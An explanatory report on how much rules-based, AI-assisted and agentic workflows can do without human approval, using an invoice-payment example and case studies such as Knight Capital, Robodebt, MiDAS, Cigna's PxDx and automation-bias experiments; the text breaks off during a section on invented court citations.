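# Rules-Based Automation, AI-Assisted Workflows and Agentic Workflows: What Each Can Do Without Human Approval

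## The three kinds of automation and what counts as human approval

Organisations commonly sort their office automation into three kinds. Rules-based automation follows steps and conditions written in advance and produces the same output for the same input and state. In an AI-assisted workflow, a model drafts, classifies or recommends, and the design leaves the decision to a person. The model is now usually a large language model, which is trained to read and write text. In an agentic workflow, the model chooses each step and carries it out with tools, such as an email account or a payment system. The agentic category has loose boundaries. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard definition of "agent" and trace the disagreement back to the computer science of the 1970s.

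The same office task can run on any of the three kinds of automation. Paying supplier invoices is a good example because the steps are familiar and a mistake costs money.

### One invoice process, three builds

When a company buys goods, it issues a purchase order, which records what it agreed to buy and at what price. The supplier later sends an invoice. O'Reilly's *Automate Three-Way Matching*, from an older accounting handbook, describes how a clerk at most companies then compared the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, which was slow and left many exceptions to sort out.

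Build R (for rules) replaces the clerk's comparison with code. It pays any invoice under $5,000 that matches its purchase order within 2%. For a $4,000 order, it pays a $4,060 invoice (1.5% over) but holds a $4,100 invoice (2.5% over). Held invoices and all invoices for $5,000 or more go to a clerk.

Commercial accounting software follows this pattern. Microsoft's *Set up Accounts payable invoice matching validation* describes a product that shows a warning icon when a discrepancy exceeds a tolerance, set as a percentage or an amount. Oracle's *Match Approval Level Options* lists options from two-way matching, which compares the order with the invoice, to four-way matching, which also checks the delivery receipt and the quantity that passed inspection. Build R uses only two-way matching, so it would pay for goods that never arrived. According to PayStream Advisors' *Three-Way Matching in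 Accounts Payable*, invoices within tolerance go through to payment "often without any human involvement".

In Build D (for drafting), a language model reads the invoice, picks out the supplier, the amount and the order number, and prepares a payment. A clerk must release the payment before any money moves.

Build A (for agent) handles an inbox. It reads suppliers' messages, replies to ask for missing order numbers, updates a supplier's record when a new address or bank account comes in, and schedules payments. It asks for human approval only when a payment is above $5,000, so it sends emails and edits records without approval.

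Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) describes nearly the same arrangement. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) includes a form of human involvement in which the agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, for example before "making a payment above a predefined amount". This wording is from version 1.0, released in January. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that IMDA updated the framework on 20 May.

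### Actions, and steps that are not actions

An action here is a step that changes something outside the system, such as a payment, a sent message or an edited record. Reading and drafting do not count. Build R therefore performs one kind of action and Build A performs several. In Build D, the only action is the payment, which the clerk releases, so the model performs none.

The distinction has some official backing. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the country's digital ministry, attributes the new risk of agents partly to their ability to change their environment, such as by updating a customer database or making a payment. IMDA likewise distinguishes an agent that can only read from a database from one that can write to it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses "action" more loosely, to include reading files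 and searching the web, but its practical advice is much the same. It says these actions are reversible and generally need no approval, while deleting files, sending emails and making purchases always do.

A draft changes nothing if it sits in a folder until someone picks it up. But if the payment system sends it at midnight unless someone deletes it, the "draft" is a delayed action. A lookup that passes an invoice's contents to an outside service is more than reading, because another company now holds the data.

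### Where a person can stand

**Approval before execution** means that a person must say yes to one specific action before it happens. The point where execution stops to wait for that yes is an approval gate. Cheng and Cheng (2026) describe how a gate can work for an agent in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*. When the agent reaches a step that meets a preset condition, such as a large financial impact or low confidence, it sends a request containing the state of the task, the proposed action, the agent's confidence level and any constraints. A separate component finds the person with the right role, contacts them by email or a messaging service, and returns their answer to the agent, which continues on that basis. Build D has a gate on every payment, Build A on payments above $5,000, and Build R on invoices that its rule does not cover.

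**A veto period** is a limited time in which a person can stop an action that will otherwise go ahead. None of the three builds has one as described, but the company could add one to Build A by having it announce each payment an hour in advance. If nobody answers, perhaps because the clerk is ill, the payment goes through, whereas a gate would leave the invoice unpaid.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, base their whole account of human involvement on the difference between requiring approval and allowing a veto. They call the approval requirement a "gate", which the process cannot pass without a person, and the veto a "switch", which nobody has to touch for the process to run. They regard this as a difference in kind, although a well-known scale of automation levels puts the two on neighbouring steps without marking the distinction.

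The value of a veto depends heavily on how long a person has to use it. Human Rights Watch's 2012 report on autonomous weapons, *Losing Humanity*, discusses an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. It quotes Peter W. Singer, a specialist in robotic warfare, who says the operator has half a second to override the machine and that few are willing to challenge it. In Singer's view, the human takes part mainly in the initial programming. An hour's notice of a $3,000 payment allows much more time to object, but it only helps if someone reads the notice.

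**Review after execution** means that a person checks actions after they have taken effect. A clerk who reads the week's payment log on Friday can ask a supplier for a refund, correct a record or tighten a limit, but cannot stop a payment that has left the bank. According to Baum and Laux, such a review affects what the system does next. They distinguish it from a veto by whether the person can step in before the output takes effect, not by how much time has passed. A clerk has four days to cancel a payment scheduled on Monday for Friday, but cannot cancel an instant transfer even a minute after it is made.

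**Standing approval** is approval that a person gives in advance to a rule or a class of actions, so that each case runs without anyone reviewing it. The finance manager who signed off on Build R's limits of $5,000 and 2% approved the rule once and, a thousand invoices later, has not looked at any of the payments it let through. Build A's emails, record edits and smaller payments also have standing approval, assuming that someone with authority decided to allow them.

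Baum and Laux describe a close equivalent, which they call anticipatory, where a person sets constraints or authorisation boundaries before the system operates. They require that the person can also inspect how the system behaves and revise the boundaries in response. If nobody can revisit a limit during the system's life, they count it as part of the system's design rather than as human involvement. By that test, Build R's limits qualify as human involvement only as long as the finance manager can still change them.

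### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Most discussion of human approval uses the phrase "human in the loop", which is older than language models. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to three fields. In aviation, the person was there to prevent unintended harm, and in the debate on autonomous weapons, to authorise consequential actions. In machine learning, the person supplied feedback or labels from which a model could learn. This last meaning has little to do with approval, since someone who labels old invoices as training data is "in the loop" but doesn't approve any payments.

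The debate over autonomous weapons produced the clearest early definitions. Human Rights Watch called a weapon "human-in-the-loop" if it could select targets and fire only with a human command, and "human-on-the-loop" if it could do both on its own while an operator could override it. A weapon that needed no human input was "out of the loop".

In the invoice example, a human in the loop approves a payment before it is made. Baum and Laux similarly define a person as in the loop if the process can produce no effective output without that person's contribution. A mandatory sign-off meets this definition even if it has become routine. The clerk in Build D who releases forty drafts without opening any is therefore still in the loop, though Baum and Laux would not call that clerk an overseer. The clerk's approval is nominal, meaning that the system records it although the clerk did not examine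 the payment.

"On the loop" is harder to define. Human Rights Watch used it in the narrow sense of a veto that can still arrive in time. n8n, a company that sells workflow software, extends it to people who supervise or review results while the process runs by itself. Baum and Laux use it even more broadly, to cover the live veto, later review and boundaries set in advance, though they distinguish between the three. Someone on the loop might therefore be able to cancel today's payment, or might only see it in a log next week. Human Rights Watch (2013) had already faced this problem with weapons, and grouped systems that had very limited human supervision with those that had no human on the loop. It is safer to use "on the loop" only for the veto, and to call the other two arrangements "review after execution" and "standing approval".

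This looseness matters when interpreting claims about where practice is heading. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, reports that nearly all interviewees agreed that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected people to move onto the loop. One interviewee, discussing the energy industry, wanted humans in the loop at the start, then released step by step as confidence in the system grew. For the invoice clerk, moving onto the loop could mean a daily list of payments to stop or a monthly audit.

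Researchers also disagree about which systems have a "human in the loop". Cheng and Cheng, following earlier work by Natarajan and others, reserve the phrase for systems in which the AI drives the decisions and calls on a person selectively. They use "AI in the loop" for systems in which the person decides and the AI only assists. Build A therefore has a human in the loop under their usage, but Build D does not. Under Baum and Laux's definition, the clerk in Build D is in the loop for every payment, while the approver in Build A is in the loop only for payments above $5,000.

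Baum and Laux can give a split answer for Build A because they apply the term to a particular decision process rather than a whole machine. Their example is a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. The driver is in the loop for the lane change and on the loop for the route. For the braking, the driver can at most adjust the settings beforehand.

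### Two questions in one label

The names of the three kinds of automation mix two questions. The first is what chooses the next step, which engineers call control flow. Code written in advance, a person, or a model at run time can make that choice. The second is who must approve the step before it takes effect.

Current definitions of an agent tend to emphasize one question or the other without making this explicit. Lassiter and Bent's survey quotes Anthropic's description of systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", which concerns the choice of steps. It also quotes OpenAI's version, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", where "independently" could refer to either question. IMDA uses "autonomy" to cover both, since in its account autonomy depends on how detailed the agent's instructions are and how far a human is involved.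 It uses a separate term, "action-space", for the range of actions that the agent's tools and permissions allow.

In Build D, the model affects what the clerk sees, but the sequence from invoice to draft to clerk is fixed.

| | What chooses the next step | Who must agree to a $3,000 payment | Who must agree to an $8,000 payment | Who must agree to a changed supplier record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
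| Build R | Code written in advance | Nobody at the time, if the invoice matches within 2% (standing approval) | A clerk | Build R does not edit records |
| Build D | Code written in advance, then the clerk | A clerk | A clerk | Build D does not edit records |
| Build A | The model | Nobody at the time (standing approval) | A person | Nobody at the time (standing approval) |

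## Rules-based automation: approval given once, to the rule

A rule in an automated system runs in four steps. A trigger, such as the arrival of an invoice or the end of a month, starts it. The software then checks the case against conditions someone wrote in advance. If the case meets them, the software carries out the action and records it in a log. Build R pays invoices this way.

Once someone with authority approves a rule, every case that meets its conditions runs under that approval. Rules-based automation, the oldest and simplest kind, therefore often carries out the most actions without a person approving each one. A payment program written decades ago can send thousands of payments overnight, while even the newest language model sends none if it only drafts them for a clerk.

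### What determinism gives and what it leaves out

Rules-based software is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input and state. An engineer can therefore read the code and list everything the system can do. Build R can pay an invoice or hold it, and no wording on an invoice will make it send an email. Testers can rerun a fixed set of cases after each code change and trace any difference in the results to that change. After a failure, investigators can usually work back from the action to the condition and data that caused it.

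These benefits apply only to the code and state that people examined. State means everything besides the input that affects the output, including stored data, settings and the software version on each machine. Two servers running different versions can each behave consistently but treat the same order differently.

A deterministic rule can also be wrong. If its formula contains an error, the software repeats that error every time, and wrong data produces wrong answers even when the formula is correct. The software also doesn't pause when circumstances change unless its author wrote a condition for that change. A clerk who had paid the same supplier forty times in an hour would probably stop and ask somebody, but a rule with no condition about repeated payments will make the forty-first payment too.

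### Old code on one server: Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker whose trades made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its automated order router led to a loss of more than $460 million. The fullest official account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

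The router split customers' orders into smaller ones, which it sent to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg had done this, using a counter to stop the smaller orders once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The new code reused the setting that had formerly switched on Power Peg, which Knight meant to delete. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

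When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg without a working counter and kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. It produced about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes, or nearly 19,000 trades per order. Knight had decided only to install the new code, not to run Power Peg again.

Staff had several chances to notice the error. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails describing the error as "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw an unusually large position building up in an account that had a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool did not display the limit, raised no alarm, and could not stop new orders. Technicians then tried to fix the problem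 by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those too.

Knight had people reviewing trades after execution, but with roughly 1,500 trades executing each second, they could not find the cause before the losses became enormous.

### Averaged income: Robodebt and MiDAS

Knight's software did something nobody at the firm intended. Two government systems ran largely as designed but caused harm over a much longer period, and both relied on the same faulty arithmetic.

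Robodebt is the common name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held figures for the whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software spread a person's annual income evenly across the year's fortnights and compared the result with each fortnightly report. If the average was higher, the system sent the person a request to show that they had not under-reported. If they failed to do so, the agency demanded repayment.

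Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. The software assigns her $1,000 for every fortnight of the year, so it counts $1,000 as undeclared income in each of the thirteen fortnights when she earned nothing. Rerunning the calculation would give the same wrong result.

A committee of the Australian Cabinet approved the scheme on 25 March 2015 as part of one of 51 budget proposals for social services. The Department of Social Services had advised that using averaging to determine entitlement was unlawful, but a Royal Commission later found that the proposal did not disclose the averaging. The ministers therefore approved the scheme without a description of its central formula. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that one official had intentionally misled officers of the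 department while the proposal was being prepared. It also found that a second official had acted corruptly in a later episode, and it cleared the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it.

Automation greatly increased the number of cases. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a legal blog's extract from the report, describes an earlier process in which officers manually reviewed about 20,000 files a year. By the end of 2016, the scheme was sending more than 20,000 automated debt notifications a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine.

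The rule did come up for review. The agency paused the scheme in January 2017 after public criticism. In April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that the second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. The scheme resumed and ran until September 2019, when the Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser on such questions, advised that aspects of the averaging did not comply with social security law.

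According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the pilot began in April 2015 and debts based solely on averaging ended in November 2019. The commission found that the process was inaccurate and did not comply with the law. *Accountability and justice*, a 2022 Senate committee report, estimated that the scheme raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The authorities pursued about 381,000 of them for almost $752 million. The government later settled a class action and reduced the averaging-based debts to zero.

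From 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used a similar process, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to search for fraud in benefit claims. *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes software that followed fixed decision trees and was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". According to an earlier opinion from the same court, MiDAS averaged a claimant's income for a quarter over every week in it, even if the person had truthfully reported earning nothing in some weeks.

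When the employer's figures and the claim differed, MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. If the claimant did not answer within 10 or 14 days, depending on whether they used electronic or paper mail, MiDAS made a finding of intentional fraud. It did the same for certain answers, even when claimants indicated that they had not given false information on purpose. The software could not assess intent. It then issued notices demanding repayment and a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, MiDAS moved to intercept their tax refunds, and if those did not cover the debt, the agency took money from their wages.

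The agency alone controlled the decision trees, which a software company turned into code. A consulting firm had recommended that MiDAS instead propose decisions for an examiner to review.

In both countries, an ordinary case went ahead unless the accused person stopped it. This resembles a veto period, except that the person with the veto was outside the organisation and might not know that the period had begun. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) recounts the case of Teddy Broe, who said that he missed the agency's messages because they went to an online account he no longer used. The agency took his tax refunds before deciding in his favour and returning the money. Grant Bauserman protested in time against a bill for $19,910, but the agency still took his tax refund six months later. More than three months then passed before it declared the findings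 void.

Michigan's own review gives an unusually direct measure of how often the findings failed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 cases from October 2013 to August 2015 in which the claimant had not appealed:

| How the agency originally handled the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
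|---|---|---|
| Resolved by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The state set out to refund more than $20.8 million. The higher figure of 93% that also circulates comes from an earlier stage of the review, which covered 22,427 cases (Associated Press, 2017).

The 85% of these claimants whose fraud findings were reversed had been wrongly accused and penalized, but some of them did owe money. The state explained that in most of the reversed cases, the person had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud.

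The gap between 85% and 44% is also weaker evidence about human review than it first appears. The agency may have referred different sorts of cases to investigators, and its staff could apply the same decision trees as the software. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's progress report on the cases with staff involvement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), attributes 72% of the reversals to averaging wages over a quarter. Human review did little to protect claimants if the reviewer averaged wages in the same way.

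The logs at least helped the court see what had happened. MiDAS marked any stage it completed automatically as "batch". One agency witness believed an examiner had decided a claimant's case, but its final stages were marked "batch" and had followed one another within seconds.

### Limits and stops that suit rules

Because engineers can list a rule's actions, they can also put numerical limits on them. The most obvious limit is a maximum value for each action, such as Build R's $5,000. But a thousand mistaken payments of $4,000 would all pass that limit and cost $4 million, so a company also needs to limit the number of actions in a given period and their total value.

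In the United States, the SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in November 2010, requires limits of this kind for brokers with direct access to exchanges. According to the SEC's Knight order, brokers' controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also be designed to block orders that appear to be duplicates or that exceed suitable limits on price or size, individually or over a short period. These checks have to happen before an order reaches the market, and at Knight's speed only software could have made them.

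Where a check is placed matters as much as what it checks. Knight checked orders before they reached the router, but the router created the faulty orders, so the SEC faulted the firm for having no adequate control at the last point before orders reached the market. Knight had a cap on order prices at that stage, but it did not cover orders received before the opening, including the 212 that caused the loss. The cap also limited only price, so it would not have stopped large numbers of orders at normal prices.

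An automatic stop shuts down the process when its behaviour looks wrong, which goes further than rejecting individual actions. The SEC suggested comparing the orders that left Knight's router with those that had entered it. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received that information. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one of its trading groups. The law firm WilmerHale's note *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* advises other brokers to have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

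Benefits agencies would need a different warning sign, because each automated debt can look normal by itself. They could suspend the rule when appeals overturn more than a set share of its findings. This signal would be slow, and it would be biased because people who never see their notices do not appeal.

An exception queue holds cases that the rule does not cover so that a person can decide them. Michigan could have sent unanswered questionnaires to such a queue instead of treating silence as proof of fraud. But a queue receives only the cases that its author defined as exceptions. Robodebt averaged irregular incomes before comparing them, which removed the irregularity that should have sent those cases to an officer.

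In a staged release, an organisation applies a rule to a small part of its operations and checks the results before extending it. Knight installed its code in stages over several days, but the exchange's new programme did not start until 1 August, so the firm had little chance during those stages to see how the code handled the orders it was meant for. Robodebt began as a pilot. A pilot shows that software runs, but it reveals a wrong formula only if someone compares the results with the facts of individual cases, such as payslips for the fortnights in question.

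All these controls depend on the people who set up and maintain them. Rule 15c3-5, already in force when Knight failed, requires a regular review of the controls and an annual certification by the chief executive. Knight's review mostly listed its controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Its chief executive signed a certificate saying the firm had "processes" to comply, and did not notice that this fell short of certifying compliance. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, in its first enforcement action under the rule.

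The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made recommendations about the earlier stage, when someone approves the rule. It said budget proposals should state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on that question. It also said that where government automates decisions, it should make the rules and algorithms available to independent experts and give affected people a clear way to seek review. If these measures had been in place in 2015, ministers would have had a better chance of learning about the averaging before they approved it.

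### A rule is also a human decision

Calling rules-based actions unapproved may seem unfair, because people wrote the rules. They may have thought harder about a rule than a clerk thinks about one of many payments in a day, and the software applies their decision without favouritism or fatigue. Baum and Laux, as described earlier, accept limits set in advance as a form of human involvement if people can still inspect and revise them.

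This objection is strong for cases that the people who wrote a rule had in mind. Whoever allowed Build R a 2% tolerance meant it to pay an invoice that was 1.5% too high. The objection also helps to place responsibility. Michigan's agency chose to treat an unanswered questionnaire as fraud, and it cannot blame the software for applying that choice. The courts have still found responsibility hard to assign. The Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found in favour of the agency's supervisors because the procedures had not violated clearly established law.

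The objection is much weaker for cases that the approvers did not foresee. Nobody at Knight considered whether to buy shares for customers who already had them. The ministers who approved Robodebt could not have considered its effect on people with irregular work if they did not know that the scheme averaged income. Officials below them did know, so people had decided to use the formula, but the people with authority to approve the scheme had not made that decision.

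Better foresight would have helped in both of those cases, but it would not have been enough in Michigan, where the agency used a rule to decide whether a person meant to deceive. That depended on facts about each claimant that the agency did not have when it wrote the rule and could not get from an unanswered questionnaire.

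## AI-assisted workflows: the model drafts and a person reviews

Michigan's software accused people of fraud without anyone looking at their circumstances. In an AI-assisted workflow, a person checks each of the model's drafts before it takes effect.

Software passes the model an input, such as an invoice, and the model writes an output, such as a payment instruction. The software saves this output as a pending record, which has no effect outside the system. A person then approves, edits or rejects it, and only approval runs the code that sends the money. In Build D, that code runs when the clerk presses the release button.

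Some health services handle correspondence this way. *Applications, Challenges, and Future Directions of Large Language Models*, a review of research on healthcare communication, describes "LLM draft-physician review", in which a large language model (LLM) writes a draft and a physician reviews it. Researchers have examined this approach as a way to reduce clinicians' workload.

Approval should apply only to the version the reviewer saw, so if the model rewrites a draft afterwards, the new version needs its own approval. Keeping both the draft and the released version lets an auditor see how often reviewers make changes. A reviewer who never makes any may not be reading the drafts, though the drafts may also be good enough to need no edits.

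In another common arrangement, the model produces a recommendation instead of a draft, and the person does the work, as when a doctor reads a suggested diagnosis and then writes their own. Most of the experiments described below used this arrangement, so their results may be optimistic for Build D, where the clerk can agree with a single click.

### What a real review requires

AHRQ, a US government agency for healthcare research, warns that having a human in the loop only works if people review AI output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do. Whether they do depends largely on four conditions that the organisation using the AI controls.

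The reviewer has to see the evidence as well as the conclusion. A draft that reads "Pay Harlow Ltd $4,060" looks the same whether or not the model copied the account number correctly. The reviewer can only find a wrong number by looking at the invoice and the supplier's record.

The reviewer also needs enough time and the right knowledge. Reviewing forty drafts at three minutes each takes two hours. If the clerk has only twenty minutes, each draft gets thirty seconds, and the company has in effect decided not to check most of them properly. A reviewer who could not have done the task alone has little to compare the draft with.

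A reviewer must be free to reject a draft without penalty. Dan Leiva, who runs an AI advisory firm, argues in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that nobody will stop a process if they are penalised for it. This is a practitioner's opinion rather than a research finding, but the incentive is easy to recognise. For example, a clerk whose manager counts payments released per hour looks less productive each time they query a draft.

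Finally, nothing should happen if the reviewer does nothing. Build D meets this condition because it has a gate rather than a veto period.

*From model failure to system harm*, an article on the safety of AI in healthcare, draws on recent work on oversight to give a similar list. It argues that a clinician's presence is not enough without knowledge, room to think, authority to decide and a real opportunity to intervene. Some legal tests of human involvement use similar criteria.

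### Why people approve bad drafts

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated recommendations, even when better, contradictory information is available. It can lead a clerk to release a wrong payment because the model proposed it (an error of commission) or to miss a duplicate invoice because the model did not flag it (an error of omission).

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), where she argued that automating most of a job can make the remaining human part harder. The designer automates as much as possible and leaves the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Monitoring is tiring, and people do it badly when very little happens. The operator also stops practising the skills needed to take over. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than before, because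 they must be ready for rare but crucial interventions.

Bainbridge's argument about industrial processes also fits Build D well. A clerk who used to enter every invoice knew which suppliers changed their prices and which sent duplicates. After two years of pressing a release button, the clerk may have forgotten, and a new clerk will never have learned. The analyst Fern Halper makes the same point about call centres in the TechTarget article. AI agents now take much of the routine work that junior staff used to learn from, so the people who receive the difficult cases know less about the process.

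An accurate model can make reviewers less careful. If 98 of every 100 drafts are correct, a clerk can check dozens in a row without finding an error, so each further check seems like a waste of time. Earlier reviews summarised by Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, found that more accurate automation increases trust and can thereby increase automation bias.

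### What happens when the advice is wrong

Researchers can measure automation bias by deliberately giving professionals wrong advice. One randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, did this with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

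Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, although they didn't have to.

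These averages cover all six cases, so the loss on the three flawed ones was probably larger. But the comparison group received correct advice and no group worked without AI, so some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. The sample was also small, and a hospital would soon stop using a tool that was wrong in half of all cases.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment that came closer to how trust develops at work. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

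| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of these mammograms wrong. The suggestions came from a simulation with an artificially high error rate, so the percentages do not apply directly to a working clinic.

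A model's advice can correct a reviewer's mistakes as well as cause them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, then showed them a model's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

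The sources had a large influence. The physicians rated whether each source supported the model's answer. When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who saw no support kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a source supported the model kept theirs in only 8 of 23.

This complicates the advice to show reviewers the evidence. The sources were informative, since the model was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters thought the sources supported its answer and on 65.8% of the others. It was reasonable for a physician to give them weight, but this offered little protection when a source only appeared to support the answer. Chanda and colleagues did not assign support at random, so some of the difference may come from harder questions. For a clerk, evidence the model has selected is weaker than the original invoice and purchase order.

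In other settings, AI advice can do more harm than good. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied pathology experts who made an estimate from a tissue sample and then saw an AI estimate. Across 560 assessments, the experts moved to the AI's side of a key threshold 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. The AI therefore caused errors in about 7% of assessments, far less than the mammography figures might suggest.

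### Where checking worked

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experimental studies published between 2015 and 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. Their review covers medicine, finance, public administration, recruitment and defence, and includes several results that favour human review.

In a recruitment experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, 93 people chose between job candidates using an AI dashboard. Those who checked the recommendations more thoroughly made better decisions. Telling participants that the system could make errors led them to check more. When the dashboard combined everything into a single matching score, people checked less, although their decisions were no worse.

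Specialist knowledge also helped. When Kücking and colleagues asked 210 nurses and physicians to assess wounds, those trained in wound care agreed less often with false recommendations. General knowledge of AI had a less straightforward effect. In Horowitz and Kahn's study of 9,000 people, those with moderate knowledge of AI relied on it too much, while those who knew the most relied on it about as much as they should. A short course might therefore raise people's confidence more than it improves their judgment. That would be consistent with the result from Pakistan, although that trial had no untrained group for comparison.

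Three of the studies found no automation bias. Their participants accepted advice that agreed with what they already believed and were sceptical of the rest. In one of them, people deciding whether to end teachers' contracts were more likely to follow a negative recommendation about a teacher with a Moroccan-sounding name. This is a different weakness, but it is still a problem for an organisation that relies on its reviewers, because a reviewer with this habit lets through errors that match their expectations.

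*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real consultations, also offers some encouraging evidence. It compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by physicians who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which the researchers took as strong evidence that physicians were not simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. But physicians who ignored the chatbot altogether would have produced the same pattern, so the result does not show that the physicians in the trial would have caught a serious error.

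The sources disagree about whether making people accountable reduces automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that this bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. Romeo and Conti find no empirical support for accountability as a remedy, since emphasising responsibility did not lead people in the recruitment experiment to check significantly more. Adding "You are responsible for this payment" above Build D's release button would probably do little.

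### Signing denials in batches: Cigna's PxDx

In experiments, participants at least have time to look at each case. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes a process in which the American health insurer's doctors hardly looked at cases at all.

Cigna's system, PxDx, compared the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and procedures that the company accepted for that diagnosis. If they did not match, a company doctor signed the denial, usually as part of a batch and without opening the patient's file. According to the internal documents that ProPublica obtained, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

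At that speed, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours of doctors' time. Five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours. A doctor had to sign the denials, but this approval was nominal. The doctors had the medical training to judge the claims but not the time, and the process did not require them to look at the evidence.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx used simple sorting technology to speed up payment for common, inexpensive tests and treatments, and that no patient was denied care, since the review took place after treatment. A review at that stage can't keep a patient from being treated, but a patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay the bill.

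Patients brought a proposed class action in California in 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed.

PxDx was a matching algorithm, so this report classes it as rules-based automation, although doctors signed its denials. It is included in this section because the doctors would have signed just as quickly if a language model had written the denials.

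### Invented citations in signed court filings

By contrast, lawyers who use language models to draft court documents usually have time to check the drafts, and checking is easy. A model can invent a court decision with a plausible name and reference, but anyone with access to a legal database can find out in a minute or two that it does not exist. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry.

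Invented decisions have still reached the courts many times. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of court rulings about AI-invented material, and by late 2025 it contained several hundred cases. Many involve people who represented themselves, so the total overstates how often lawyers sign such filings.

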